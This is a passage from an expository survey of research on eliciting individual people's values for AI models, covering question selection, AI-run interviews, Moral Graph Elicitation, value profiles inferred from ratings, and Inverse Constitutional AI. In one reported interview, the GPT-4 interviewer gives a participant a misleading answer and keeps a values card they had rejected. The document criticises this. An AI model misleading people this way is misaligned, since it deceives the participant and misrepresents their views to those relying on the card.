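Here q is a question, y is a possible answer, θ is the person's weights, and the sum runs over the possible answers. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of one bit.

Suppose the program has just two guesses about the woman and considers them equally likely.

| | Career growth | Living near parents | Free time |
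|---|---|---|---|
| Guess 1, career first | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Guess 2, parents first | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The program could ask her to choose between a job with more career growth and a job near her parents. By the formula that reward models use, she would pick career growth with a probability of 88% under guess 1 and 12% under guess 2. Either answer would raise the probability of one guess to 88% and lower the other to 12%, reducing the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.53 bits, a gain of 0.47 bits. A choice between career growth and free time would separate the guesses less well (73% against 27%) and gain only 0.16 bits, so the program asks the first question. If she picks the job near her parents, the program gives guess 2 a probability of 88% and uses the updated probabilities to choose the next question. In the real system, each option combines two features, and a language model turns the comparison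 into an ordinary question with examples.

Handa and colleagues tested OPEN on news articles. Each condition had about 40 people, and the task was to predict their choices within 15 pairs of real headlines. OPEN did best when it both chose the questions and made the predictions. When a language model made the predictions instead, answers to open questions, which can include things not on a preset list, were far more useful than choices between pairs.

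OPEN can't learn about anything outside its ten features. If "whether my brother helps" isn't one of them, no questions, however well chosen, will reveal it. The language model in effect writes a small value framework for a single domain, with much the same advantages and gaps as Schwartz's.

The researchers also asked participants to rank the ten features by importance. Predictions from these rankings were less accurate than predictions from the weights OPEN had learned. OPEN's own ranking also predicted less well once the researchers discarded the weights behind it, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that people don't know what matters to them. Part of the problem is that a ranking leaves out how much more one feature matters than another, which people find hard to state.

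### Interviews since 2025

Both methods treat a person's preferences as already formed. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) instead assume that people partly form their preferences while thinking about a new situation. In their first study, 21 students watched a computer character gather apples on a small grid where other characters owned some of the orchards, then said whether it behaved respectfully and why. A language model guessed which features each student was relying on, suggested others, and asked for a response. Next, the system showed the student the case it was least certain about. A language model used the whole conversation to judge new cases on that student's behalf.

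It matched the students' later judgements 68% of the time, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective exchange (chance is 50%). In a second study, nine people judged dilemmas for self-driving cars, and the figures were 65% and 53%. A small neural network trained on 30 labelled dilemmas per person did better than conversation in the second study, reaching 79%, but the same approach reached only 59% in the first. Examples seem to work well when there are plenty of them and the rule behind them is easy to learn.

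The first study is also good evidence against relying on the name of a value. The students used twelve different criteria for "respectful". One student looked only at whether the character stayed in its own quarter of the grid, while three others used seven criteria each. Only two students used the same set.

Some of the improvement shown by the 68%, however, may come from students moving towards the system's description of them. They judged the test cases after the conversation, and the system's suggestions had led some of them to revise what they meant by respect. Li and colleagues looked for such an effect and found none, since people who had talked to the model said yes to each test case about as often as people who had only written a paragraph. But they compared group totals, which would have stayed the same if the model had pushed some people towards yes and as many others towards no.

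Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either a trained but non-expert human or a small AI model running on the researchers' own computers. The chats were about asking for help with one's studies, so the results concern interviewing in general, not asking about values in particular. The AI asked more than twice as many questions in about the same time and got roughly 65% more text from students. Answers were almost always on topic in both groups. The researchers found no difference in how specific the answers were, but with so few students they could have missed a gap of up to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. Only students who talked to the AI skipped questions. On the first day the AI repeated itself and once produced long irrelevant passages, and the researchers discarded all four of that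 day's AI interviews.

*AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026) examines what an interview adds to a questionnaire. AI models interviewed 571 people in Germany about migration, by voice or text, and the participants then answered every migration item from the German national election study. The interviews contained considerations that the questionnaire didn't cover, and subgroups with similar scores thought about migration in markedly different ways. To illustrate how people can have the same score for different reasons, the researchers imagine three people who give identical anti-immigration answers. One can't find a flat. Another likes his immigrant colleagues and makes his own distinction between "sustainable" and "excessive" immigration. The third is repeating what her family says. The three might well give different answers to a new question, such as whether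 to admit more builders.

These are political attitudes, not basic values, and richer material doesn't necessarily improve predictions. Still, the result supports the main argument for free text, and the sample is much larger than in earlier work.

### From an interview to a values card

The most developed method for interviewing people about their values is Moral Graph Elicitation, which Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* It is meant to guide one model that serves many people, and its values cards are one kind of thick model of value.

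Klingefjord and colleagues start from the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria that people use in making choices and that are "not merely instrumental". For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion counts as a value, because it reflects something the person cares about for its own sake, while the first just makes the dinner possible.

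The interview begins with a question that somebody might put to a chatbot. In the trial there were three to choose from:

- a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do;
- a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old who refuses to do homework behave;
- someone asks what weapons the rioters of January 6 used.

The participant says what the chatbot should take into account. Most people answer with a rule, a goal or a slogan, so the interviewer (GPT-4 with written instructions) tries to move from that answer to a real choice. It can ask what the participant pays attention to in similar choices, what good thing the rule protects, when the participant has lived by the value, or whom they admire who does. It looks for meaningful choices, in which people see the options as better or worse in themselves, for example as honest or cowardly, and not just as more or less useful.

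The interviewer uses these answers to list what the participant paid attention to and checks that each item matters for its own sake. It then writes a values card with a title, a one-sentence summary and a short list of what to look for. The participant can ask for changes. If someone else has already produced a card that seems to describe the same value, the participant sees that card instead and says how well it fits. In a later check, 95% of participants felt the merged card represented them well.

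The list on a values card is much more useful to a model that has to judge an answer than a word like "honesty". Klingefjord and colleagues show three cards that could all be called "honesty". One is about matching claims to the strength of the evidence, another about noticing how others might misread one's words, and the third about speaking in a way that feels true to oneself.

The filter for instrumental criteria is harder to apply here than in the restaurant example, and Klingefjord and colleagues concede that the distinction is a bit vague. The woman might say that she looks for someone who can reach her parents quickly. That is arguably just a means of keeping them safe, so a strict interviewer would remove it and record "my parents are safe and cared for" instead. But the need to reach them quickly is the reason monthly flights home won't help, so a filter that keeps only ultimate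 concerns may drop details a model needs to give the right advice.

### One participant's card

Klingefjord and colleagues publish one full interview. Their program rated this participant's first answer the most ideological of the first answers about abortion. The participant wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that life is sacred, and that an abortion would be murder.

The interviewer asked twice for a personal experience before the participant recalled thinking they were pregnant while at college. They wrote that they would have had an abortion because they were mainly concerned about themselves. When the interviewer asked what stood out, they described how scared they had been and said that they hadn't considered the full outcome and now think about how others would feel. They added that the Bible gives guidance in nearly any circumstance. The interviewer asked whether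 consulting it made them more confident and more aligned with their values, and they agreed in almost the same words.

Under the resulting card, "Religious Adherence", ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The card lists situations where those beliefs guide decisions, actions that fit the beliefs, the consequences of not following them, and feelings of "loyalty and blessing". The participant had used neither "loyalty" nor "blessing". The card omits the sanctity of life, which the participant raised first, and what they said about other people's feelings.

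The participant then objected that the card was right for Christians, but that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their own faith would violate the participant's own faith. The interviewer replied that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". This was misleading, because the method is meant to produce one set of values for a model that everyone uses. The participant objected again, then accepted the card "only with fellow Christians". The interviewer thanked them and ended the conversation, leaving the card unchanged.

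The method used a real memory to turn a slogan into something a model could act on. But the card contains a general principle of respect for each user's religion, which the participant had rejected twice, so someone who read only the card would take the participant for a religious pluralist.

### When one value is wiser than another

Participants also compare the cards, because the cards alone don't determine which values a model should follow. Under the method's definition, a person considers value A wiser than value B in a context if they no longer need B there once they have learned to choose by A. This might be because A makes clear what was important about B all along, or because A balances B against something else that matters.

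People rarely think in these terms, so GPT-4 wrote short stories about someone who moves from one card to the other. For the parenting question, one card was about inspiring discipline and another about igniting curiosity. GPT-4 first proposed that both were really about a sense of achievement and personal growth. It then proposed that the person in the story had learned that curiosity can drive these better than discipline alone. Each participant read three such stories and said whether the person had become wiser. If most readers agreed, the program drew a link from the first card to the second for that context. Curiosity and "fostering a healthy family environment" got no link, because moving between them would change the subject. The cards and links make up the moral graph.

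To find the leading card for a context, the researchers ran PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. A card's score rises with every card it improves on, and rises more if that card had itself improved on others. If one participant finds A wiser than B and another finds D wiser than A, D gets some credit for B as well. In the abortion case, the card most often produced by women who had considered an abortion was "Informed Autonomy". It climbed in this ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. The researchers take this as a sign that the method can find relevant experience without anyone naming the experts in advance, though a single card is weak evidence.

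"Religious Adherence" ended up in the religion branch of the graph, where the winning card is "Faith-anchored personal growth". Under that card, the chatbot should consider the user's own relationship with their faith and the importance of personal conscience. If the participant believes that there is only one way to God, this card is even further from what they said. Klingefjord and colleagues present the movement as a reduction in ideology, though the participant might see it as a loss of content.

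### The trial with 500 Americans

Klingefjord and colleagues ran the whole process with 500 people who matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. It took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of participants produced a card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 links. Afterwards, 89.1% said they felt well represented, and people whose first answers were slogans felt as well represented as anyone else.

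The other headline figure is that 89% thought the result was fair, which the researchers describe in three ways. Their summary says that 89% agreed the final graph was fair. The results section explains that participants saw their own card between two neighbours, one that others had judged wiser and one less wise, and that 89% found its position fair. An appendix says that 89% of people with a "less wise" card endorsed the winning card ahead of their own. The second description is the safest reading because it comes with the actual procedure. On that reading, the figure doesn't show that participants had inspected and approved a graph of 85 values.

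Voters also rarely disagreed about the links. In the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the first report on the trial, only 2 of 71 possible links were dropped because voters disagreed about the direction. But GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues say they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Showing other participants an equally well-written story in the opposite direction would help settle this. If a majority also found the person in that story wiser, the votes would be measuring the quality of the stories.

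Participants saw cards from their own scenario mixed with cards from the other two, and picked those they considered wise to apply. They chose cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from the others 38.3%. The researchers conclude that the cards apply to new situations. The near-equal rates could also mean that many cards are too general to belong to any particular situation, which would weaken the claim that they give detailed guidance.

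All of this took place in one country, and Klingefjord and colleagues name Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates as places where people's values might not converge in the same way. They also note that they asked participants which values the participants would apply themselves, and that the right values for a chatbot may differ from those for a human adviser.

Nobody in the trial used a model trained on the graph. The Meaning Alignment Institute expected satisfaction to fall once the graph had consequences that some people disliked. The institute later released a model, *WiseLLama-8B* (2024), but trained it on synthetic conversations, in which a model had worked out what to attend to. The main question about the 500 participants' values is whether people would recognise them in a model's behaviour, and it is still open because no paper accompanies WiseLLama-8B.

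### How interviews fail, and how to notice

The most serious failure, seen in the published interview, is that people accept what the interviewer suggests. This is hard to detect afterwards because the usual check is to show people the text and ask if it is right, and people who accept a leading summary will probably also accept a card based on it. In Yun and colleagues' month-long chatbot study, 13 of the 20 participants ended up convinced that AI can understand human values, despite the errors participants had pointed out. The researchers warn that people may rely too much on an AI's explanation of them.

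Showing participants the written description of their values works better if each line is paired with the participant's own words that support it. "Loyalty and blessing" would have had no supporting quote. The interviewer should also ask what is missing and record any condition the participant attaches. A developer could also show participants two descriptions, their own and one written for somebody with similar views, and ask which is theirs. If they can't tell, their approval is weak evidence that the description captures their values.

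Interviewers can also fail by not listening. In the study by Handa and colleagues, one user of an open-question chatbot complained that it ignored much of the input, as though it had its own "agenda", and another that it kept repeating the same question. The setting can also affect people's answers. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), students at a US university tended to associate the phrase "AI interviewer" with job interviews. People who feel assessed may describe the values of a good candidate rather than their own.

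Interviews probably work better for articulate people, since long and specific answers give a model more to work with. The evidence is only indirect. Most of the participants in these studies were students or members of online survey panels, who are used to typing answers. Wuttke and colleagues found that participants rated the interview at least as highly as the questionnaire, but the ratings come only from people who finished, and completion rates differed between voice and text. A developer can check for this problem by comparing how well the model predicts the choices of people who wrote a lot and people who wrote little. If there is a gap, yes-or-no questions may narrow it, since they did better than written paragraphs in every domain that Li and colleagues tested.

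Another risk is that the results depend on the software. Wuttke and colleagues tried GPT-5, which OpenAI had released shortly before their interviews began, but it lost focus and asked so many follow-up questions that interviews became far too long. They kept GPT-4o, for which they already had instructions that worked. Identifying values in the transcripts is also unstable. *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (2026) compares language models with experts at identifying Schwartz's values in interviews. Changing the wording of the instructions often made the models' results vary more than the experts' judgements did, and combining several models brought the results closer to the experts'.

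Repeating the interview and the extraction separately helps show why cards differ. If several runs on the same transcript give different cards, the fault is in the extraction. If each transcript gives a stable card but a second interview a month later gives a different one, either the interviewer steered the conversation differently or the person has changed their mind. The developer will have to ask which happened.

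The remaining failure is that people describe one set of values and choose by another, as with the email address ending in .edu. Researchers can test for this by holding back some choices and checking whether the description predicts them. Li and colleagues, Handa and colleagues, and Blair and colleagues all did this. The trial of Moral Graph Elicitation did not, so its values cards have strong approval ratings but haven't been shown to predict choices. A mismatch doesn't always mean the description is wrong. If the woman says that her parents come first and then takes the job, she may have described herself badly, or her employer may have pressured her. The interviewer should ask her about the mismatch before changing the description.

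Most people would refuse to leave frail parents without any care, so a model could predict that choice without knowing anything about the woman. To check for this, the developer should also have the model make the same predictions with no description, and again with another participant's description. If the other participant's description predicts her choices as well as her own does, the interview has recorded only what people in general care about.

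## Describing one person's values from their past ratings

Interviews take time and record only what people notice about themselves and are willing to say. But many people have already rated chatbot answers, flagged offensive comments or filled in surveys, and a developer can infer each person's values from these responses. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) does this with two language models, an encoder and a decoder.

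### From ratings to a text and back

The encoder reads some of a rater's judgements and writes a value profile, here a bulleted list of values or beliefs that the rater may hold. It is instructed to list general beliefs that could apply in other situations, and it may speculate as long as the list is exhaustive. The decoder reads the profile and a new question, then gives a probability for each answer the rater could choose. It doesn't receive the earlier ratings, so the profile is its only information about the rater.

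Suppose the woman with the job offer abroad had rated twenty pieces of career advice. The encoder might write that she puts family duties before promotion and is open to paid help. The decoder might then give a 70% chance that she would reject new advice to take the job and leave her family duties to her brother.

Sorensen and colleagues trained only the decoder, using the answers of other raters. The encoder is an ordinary model given written instructions. Training both might have improved the predictions, but the profiles could then have become a code that only the decoder can use.

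They also tested whether the decoder takes the words in their usual sense. For each question, they picked the two profiles that led to the most different predictions and asked another model to match profiles to predictions. For example, when the question was whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine, the decoder predicted "immoral" from a profile that put the collective good first and "moral" from one that put individual liberty first. The matching model was right 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good evidence that the decoder follows the text of a profile, at least when the profiles differ sharply, but it doesn't show that the text is true of the rater.

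### Usable information

To compare profiles with other descriptions of a rater, Sorensen and colleagues measure how much each one improves predictions. The loss for one prediction is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the decoder gave to the rater's actual answer. A confident correct prediction has a loss near 0, and a confident wrong one has a large loss. If L(R) is the average loss on new answers when the decoder has description R of the rater, and L(nothing) is the average loss when it has only the question, then

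usable information in R = L(nothing) − L(R)

If the loss is 0.90 with no description, 0.70 with demonstrations and 0.75 with a profile, then the demonstrations contain 0.20 of usable information and the profile contains 0.15. The profile therefore preserves 0.15/0.20, or 75%, of the usable information in the demonstrations. At these losses, the decoder typically gives the correct answer a probability of about 41% with no description, 47% with the profile and 50% with the demonstrations.

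What is "usable" depends on the decoder as well as the description, so a better decoder might get more out of the same profile. The measure also concerns a rater's answers rather than their values. A remark that the rater gives low marks to everything could score well without describing what the rater cares about.

### How much a profile keeps

Sorensen and colleagues used six datasets in which people chose from fixed answers. They trained the decoder on half of the raters and tested it on the other half, repeating this for five random splits. They used part of each rater's judgements to write the profile and the rest to check the predictions. Two datasets had fewer than 10,000 ratings each and gave noisy results. On one of them, the profile appeared to preserve 220% of the information in the demonstrations, because the measured information was close to zero for both. The table gives the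 results for the four large datasets, with profiles written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Dataset and task | Loss with no description | Usable information: demographics | Usable information: profile | Usable information: demonstrations | Share preserved by profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA, US political opinions | 0.987 | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 | 74% |
| Hatespeech-Kumar, hate speech | 0.569 | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.079 | 76% |
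| DICES, toxicity in conversations | 0.668 | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.105 | 71% |
| ValuePrism, moral judgements | 0.852 | no data | 0.286 | 0.305 | 94% |

Demonstrations did best on every dataset, and profiles preserved more than 70% of the demonstrations' usable information. A profile was about as informative as eight past answers on OpinionQA, and as four to eight on the hate speech and toxicity datasets. But the encoder needs to be a capable model. Profiles written by two smaller models preserved only 18% and 33% of the information on hate speech, and on DICES they led to worse predictions than giving no description.

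The 71% for DICES may also overstate how much the profiles preserve. According to the main text, the profiles come from the same examples as the demonstrations. In the technical notes, however, the encoder read all the ratings set aside for it, while the decoder in the demonstration condition read at most 16. DICES has about 400 ratings per person, so the encoder would have read about 200 on average. If the notes are right, the profile preserves 71% of what a decoder can learn from 16 ratings, and a smaller share of what it could learn from all of them. The limit matters much less for hate speech, where people gave about 43 ratings each and the decoder could read up to 32.

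Each "rater" in ValuePrism, a dataset from the Value Kaleidoscope project, is a value, right or duty rather than a person, and GPT-4 wrote its verdicts. The 94% result shows that an encoder can largely recover a value from the verdicts GPT-4 wrote for it.

In the three datasets with human raters, profiles reduced the loss by only 10% to 12%. On hate speech, the decoder was right 70.5% of the time with no description, 74.8% with a profile and 76.3% with demonstrations. Nobody knows how much of the remaining error comes from the decoder and how much from raters who would answer differently if asked again.

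### Demographics compared with past answers

Developers often describe a user by age, sex, nationality and similar facts. In the datasets on hate speech and toxicity, a full set of such facts barely improved the decoder's predictions. They helped on OpinionQA, slightly more than a profile did, but most of that benefit came from political ideology, which gave 0.091 of usable information on its own. Sex, race, education and income each gave 0.004 or less. Ideology is arguably a summary of someone's values, so its usefulness is a weak argument for describing people by their background. Combining demographics with the profile gave 0.158, as much as 32 past answers.

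In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) turned 253 questions from the World Values Survey into plain statements, such as "I feel very secure these days". This gave them about 242 statements for each of 93,000 people in more than 70 countries. For 800 of these people, they gave models between 50 and 200 of the person's statements and asked them to choose that person's answers to 39 other questions. The models worked directly from the statements, without an intermediate profile of the person.

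The table shows the percentage of correct answers. In the coarse version, models only had to get the direction of an answer right, such as secure or insecure. In the fine version, they also had to get the degree right.

| Method | Coarse | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no information about the person | 54.8 | 33.1 |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3 | 40.7 |
| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's statements | 63.5 | 35.6 |
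| The most common answer worldwide, for everyone | 65.0 | 48.7 |
| The most common answer among the people most similar to this one | 73.7 | 59.5 |
| A small model trained on other people's answers | 74.7 | 60.6 |

Given 200 statements about a person, GPT-4o did worse than a rule that gives everyone the same answer. On the fine version, it did better with demographics than with the statements. Jiang and colleagues conclude that demographics can't replace a precise description of someone's values, but these rows are weak support for that. They mainly show that a 2024 model without special training couldn't predict how people usually answer the survey and made poor use of information about an individual.

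Their results with trained models are better evidence. A small model trained and tested with value statements got 73.5% right on the coarse version. One trained and tested with demographics got 67.4%, only slightly better than always guessing the most common answer. This agrees with Sorensen and colleagues, whose decoder was also trained and so had already learned how raters answer on average. Both studies suggest that what people have said or chosen predicts their new answers better than their background does, provided the model has learned how the two relate. Without that training, a profile in a prompt may help much less. When Sorensen and colleagues used decoders that weren't trained on the dataset in question, predictions were worse.

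The trained model only just beat the method that looks up similar people, which needs no language model. But that method could search everyone's answers, and it did clearly worse when limited to 1,600 people. It also needs people to have answered the same questions, whereas a model that reads text can use any statement, including one that nobody else has made.

### Grouping people by profile

A developer may not want a separate profile for every user, so Sorensen and colleagues also sort raters into a few groups, each sharing one profile. They pick 100 profiles at random as candidates, and the decoder predicts the answer to every question under each one. A program then adds up how badly each candidate predicts each rater's known answers. It searches for the small set of candidates that gives the lowest total loss when each rater is assigned the best one in the set.

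Here is an invented case with four raters and three candidates.

| Rater | "Tolerates blunt language" | "Sensitive to harm" | "It depends on context" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Ben | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Cleo | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Dev | 7 | 2 | 4 |

If everyone had to share one profile, "It depends on context" would be best, with a total loss of 15. With two profiles, the program might start with "Tolerates blunt language" and "It depends on context", for a total of 13. It then keeps one fixed and tries replacements for the other. Swapping "It depends on context" for "Sensitive to harm" lowers the total to 10, and no further swap helps, so the program stops. The final pair doesn't include the profile that was best for the whole group. Ana and Ben get the tolerant profile, and Cleo and Dev get the sensitive one. A new rater joins whichever group's profile best predicts a few of their known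 answers. Unlike many other clustering methods, this one doesn't require raters to have judged the same items.

Two profiles preserved 60% of the usable information in the demonstrations on DICES. On OpinionQA, the paper's text gives 51%, but its detailed results work out to 56%. Two profiles were useless for hate speech and ValuePrism, and eight preserved only 46% for hate speech and 23% for ValuePrism. Perhaps opinions in these two datasets don't fall into a few camps, or perhaps the 100 candidates didn't include the right profiles.

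On OpinionQA, almost everyone in one of the two groups called themselves conservative, and most people in the other called themselves liberal, although neither model was given this information. On DICES, the four groups did not follow divisions of age, sex, race, education or country. Wu and Bodhwani point out that good predictions for individuals or groups don't show that a model represents a population. Representing a population depends on how many people hold each view.

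### When a profile predicts well but describes badly

An encoder has to infer the reasons behind a person's choices. The woman refused a transfer and took a job in her home town, which could mean that she puts her parents' care first or that she doesn't like to leave familiar places. Profiles based on either explanation would fit her record, but they would predict different choices if her parents decided to move abroad with her. Tests on choices similar to her past ones can't show which profile is right. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder may choose arbitrarily among several possible explanations.

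In their results on DICES, for example, giving each rater one of eight shared profiles preserved 93% of the information, while a profile written specially for the rater preserved 71%. The shared profiles came from a random sample, so most raters received a text about somebody else, yet it predicted their answers better than the text about them. This is probably because the program chose each shared profile by checking it against the rater's known answers, whereas the encoder wrote the individual ones without any such check. A developer could similarly have the encoder write several profiles for each person and keep the one that best predicts ratings the encoder hasn't seen. This would improve accuracy, but the chosen profile could still be wrong about the person's reasons.

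Some of the text criticizes the rater rather than describing their values. The tolerant DICES profile lists a "lack of awareness of subtle forms of toxicity", and the sensitive one mentions inconsistency in applying criteria. Few people would accept these as descriptions of what they care about. Both profiles also describe the rater as putting intention before impact, so that can't explain why the two groups disagree.

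*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), a later study, goes further in this direction. It uses value profiles as a comparison method, and under its instructions a profile covers the criteria behind the rater's judgements as well as their strictness, wording, explanation style and quirks. These extra details may help a model imitate the rater, but they are of little use for giving that person advice.

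ValuePrism is the only one of the six datasets where the true value behind the ratings is known. When the decoder received that value instead of an inferred profile, usable information rose from 0.286 to 0.358. This was also more than 32 demonstrations provided, so an accurate short text can be more informative than a long list of examples. But GPT-4 produced these ratings from the value's name, and a real person's choices don't follow so neatly from a single phrase.

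The obvious way to check real people's profiles is to show the profiles to them. Sorensen and colleagues leave this to future work, so there is no evidence yet on whether raters would recognise themselves in them. Outside readers are a poor substitute, since Poole and Jahanbakhsh note that even trained annotators agree only moderately about which values a text expresses.

Having few ratings makes all of this worse. In the study, some raters had only two judgements for the profile, yet the encoder's instructions still asked for an exhaustive list. It would be safer to let the encoder output "no evidence". *Value Faces* (2026), which infers scores on Schwartz's ten values from people's conversations, found in a pilot that models without a "no data" option gave low scores to values that had not come up. If the woman had only rated advice about salaries, such a model might infer that she cares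 little about her parents.

### Privacy when nobody asked

An encoder can write down values that a person has never stated and may want to keep private, whereas people in an interview can decide what to reveal. This is a practical risk, because the OpinionQA groups separated conservatives from liberals even though they were formed without using anyone's stated ideology. That isn't surprising for a survey about politics, but someone who declines to name a party may not expect their other answers to reveal one. Jiang and colleagues add that a system built around a person's values could be used to manipulate their political views, and that people should give informed consent before anyone uses their data in this way.

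Storing the raw ratings instead of a profile doesn't solve the problem, since anyone who holds them can use an encoder to produce a profile later. A profile is short and readable, which makes it easier to misuse but also lets the person it describes check and change it. Sorensen and colleagues compare this to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people should adjust their principles and particular judgements until the two fit. The ratings suggest principles, and the person decides which to endorse. Sorensen and colleagues also suggest that it may be better to let people write their own profiles, for instance through an interview. Shared profiles offer some protection too, because a system needs to store only which group someone belongs to, although it still needs their ratings to assign them to one.

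### When to keep the demonstrations

Demonstrations are a better choice than written profiles when accurate prediction is the only goal. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the overall winner of a competition to predict how individual raters would judge irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and logical entailment. The system put as many of a rater's past judgements as possible into the prompt, about 16 to 35 depending on the dataset, and used no written profiles. Using only one example made results significantly worse in 7 of 8 comparisons, while removing demographics made almost no difference. The runner-up, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), also relied on past judgements.

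These tasks involve taste and interpretation more than values, and neither system was compared with a written profile. They still show where a summary is likely to fail. People can often recognise sarcasm without being able to say how, so an encoder may find no general belief to write down. The same goes for tasks where a model has to write as a particular person would. On the one dataset where raters explained their answers in their own words, Sorensen and colleagues found that demonstrations helped a decoder predict the explanations and profiles did not, possibly because demonstrations also show a person's style. The dataset was small, so the finding is tentative.

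Demonstrations also have drawbacks. The competition system could use only what fitted into a prompt of 3,000 tokens (short pieces of text). The irony test took 23.5 hours on one processor (about 4.5 seconds per prediction), though Sorensen and Choi had not tried to make it fast. The choice of model also matters. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025), models were often worse at learning a pattern of judgements from examples after the usual training for chat than before it. Accuracy was significantly lower in 35 of 76 comparisons and higher in 7.

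Recent work suggests that developers can combine a description of a person with that person's past choices. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), people described their taste in app designs, typically in 28 words. A system that used these descriptions to pick designs won 50.9% of comparisons, and 60.35% when it also used a few of each person's past choices. *Aplaud* (2026) tested profiles that combined demographics with ten survey answers. Removing the profiles made every method less accurate, including methods that also trained a small part of the model on each user's other answers. Neither study is strictly about values, and it is unclear whether the demographics or the survey answers in the *Aplaud* profiles helped.

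The woman has made only three relevant choices, so a developer should put all three in the prompt. A summary would save almost no space and could replace her reasons with a guess. If she had rated hundreds of answers, a profile would be worth writing, mainly so that she could read and correct it. The developer should still withhold some of her ratings from the encoder to check whether her corrections improve the predictions.

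## Turning a set of choices into written principles

A value profile describes the person behind a set of choices. A developer can also turn the choices into principles that a model can apply directly when picking between two answers. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to automate this. The method reverses constitutional training, which uses written principles to make choices. It starts with choices from one person or thousands and looks for a short list of principles that would lead a model to choose the same way.

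### From pairs of answers to a short list

The method has five steps:

1. A language model reads one pair of answers at a time, along with the rater's choice, and proposes principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output". By default it does this under two differently worded prompts, which gives a wider range of principles.
2. A program turns each principle into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding) and groups principles with similar numbers.
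3. The program keeps one principle from each group at random and discards the rest as duplicates.
4. A model applies each remaining principle to the pairs. For every pair, it records a vote for one of the answers or marks the principle as not relevant.
5. The program drops principles that were relevant to less than 10% of the pairs or that produced more wrong votes than right ones. It ranks the others by right votes minus wrong votes and keeps the top few.

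To check how well the list reproduces the data, Findeis and colleagues give it to a model along with pairs that weren't used to write it, then measure how often the model's picks match the raters' choices. When they left out steps 4 and 5, results fell on every dataset, so a model's plausible explanation of a choice isn't very useful until someone has tested it on other choices.

A model can also match the raters' choices because it already has similar preferences. On AlpacaEval, a public set of 648 comparisons, GPT-4o agreed with the raters about as often without a list as with one, because its training had already given it similar preferences. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed every choice and ran the method again. GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed choices with the new lists, compared with 27% without a list. This is good evidence that written principles can change a model's decisions.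 But GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, did no better than chance with the same lists.

The researchers also wrote a list of three principles for each of two users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each list improved predictions of its own user's choices but not the other user's. The users had made only 9 and 12 choices, and the researchers tested the lists on the same choices they had used to write them, so the result doesn't show that such a list would predict a user's future choices.

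### Coverage and accuracy

Coverage and accuracy describe how a single principle performs. Coverage is the share of pairs to which it applies, and accuracy is the share of those pairs on which its vote matches the rater's choice.

Findeis and colleagues report coverage and accuracy for some principles that suggest bias in the AlpacaEval raters. Preferring a numbered list had 12% coverage and 73% accuracy, which works out to about 58 right votes and 21 wrong ones. Preferring the overly long answer had 80% coverage but only 52% accuracy, or about 272 right votes and 249 wrong ones. The list principle applies to far fewer pairs, but its right votes exceed its wrong ones by 37, compared with 23 for the length principle.

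A principle's high accuracy means little if it applies to very few pairs. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) reports a run of the inverse method on AlpacaEval that kept thirty principles. On the training data, the principles had a median accuracy of 100% but a median coverage of 0.4%, or about two pairs out of 520. On new pairs, their median coverage was zero and their average accuracy was 59%. This is partly because Clifford and colleagues selected principles by how much each improved a majority vote on the training data, without the 10% cut-off, so very narrow ones could get through.

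### Who applies the principles and who combines them

A list of good principles doesn't settle which answer to choose when two principles conflict. To study this, Clifford and colleagues divide the work into three roles. A discoverer proposes principles, an annotator (here a model) applies each principle to each pair, and an executor combines the votes into one decision. In the original method, the executor is usually a model that reads the whole list and picks an answer, so nobody can see how it weighs one principle against another.

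They used choices from AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries talked to chatbots about values and controversial topics. Six models on each dataset gave 18 configurations. In each, they held the principles fixed and changed only the executor. The executors were a model judge that read the list; a majority vote that counted the annotator's votes; a priority rule that followed the applicable principle with the highest accuracy; and a trained decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the votes. The table gives averages on held-out choices, in percent. "Refined" means an improved way of writing principles, described below.

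| Executor | Choices reproduced, original principles | Choices reproduced, refined principles | Agreement with model judge, original | Agreement with model judge, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 64.5 | 65.5 | | |
| Majority vote | 60.7 | 64.6 | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| Priority rule | 60.1 | 62.5 | 71.0 | 75.2 |
| Decision tree | 58.0 | 62.3 | 67.3 | 74.8 |

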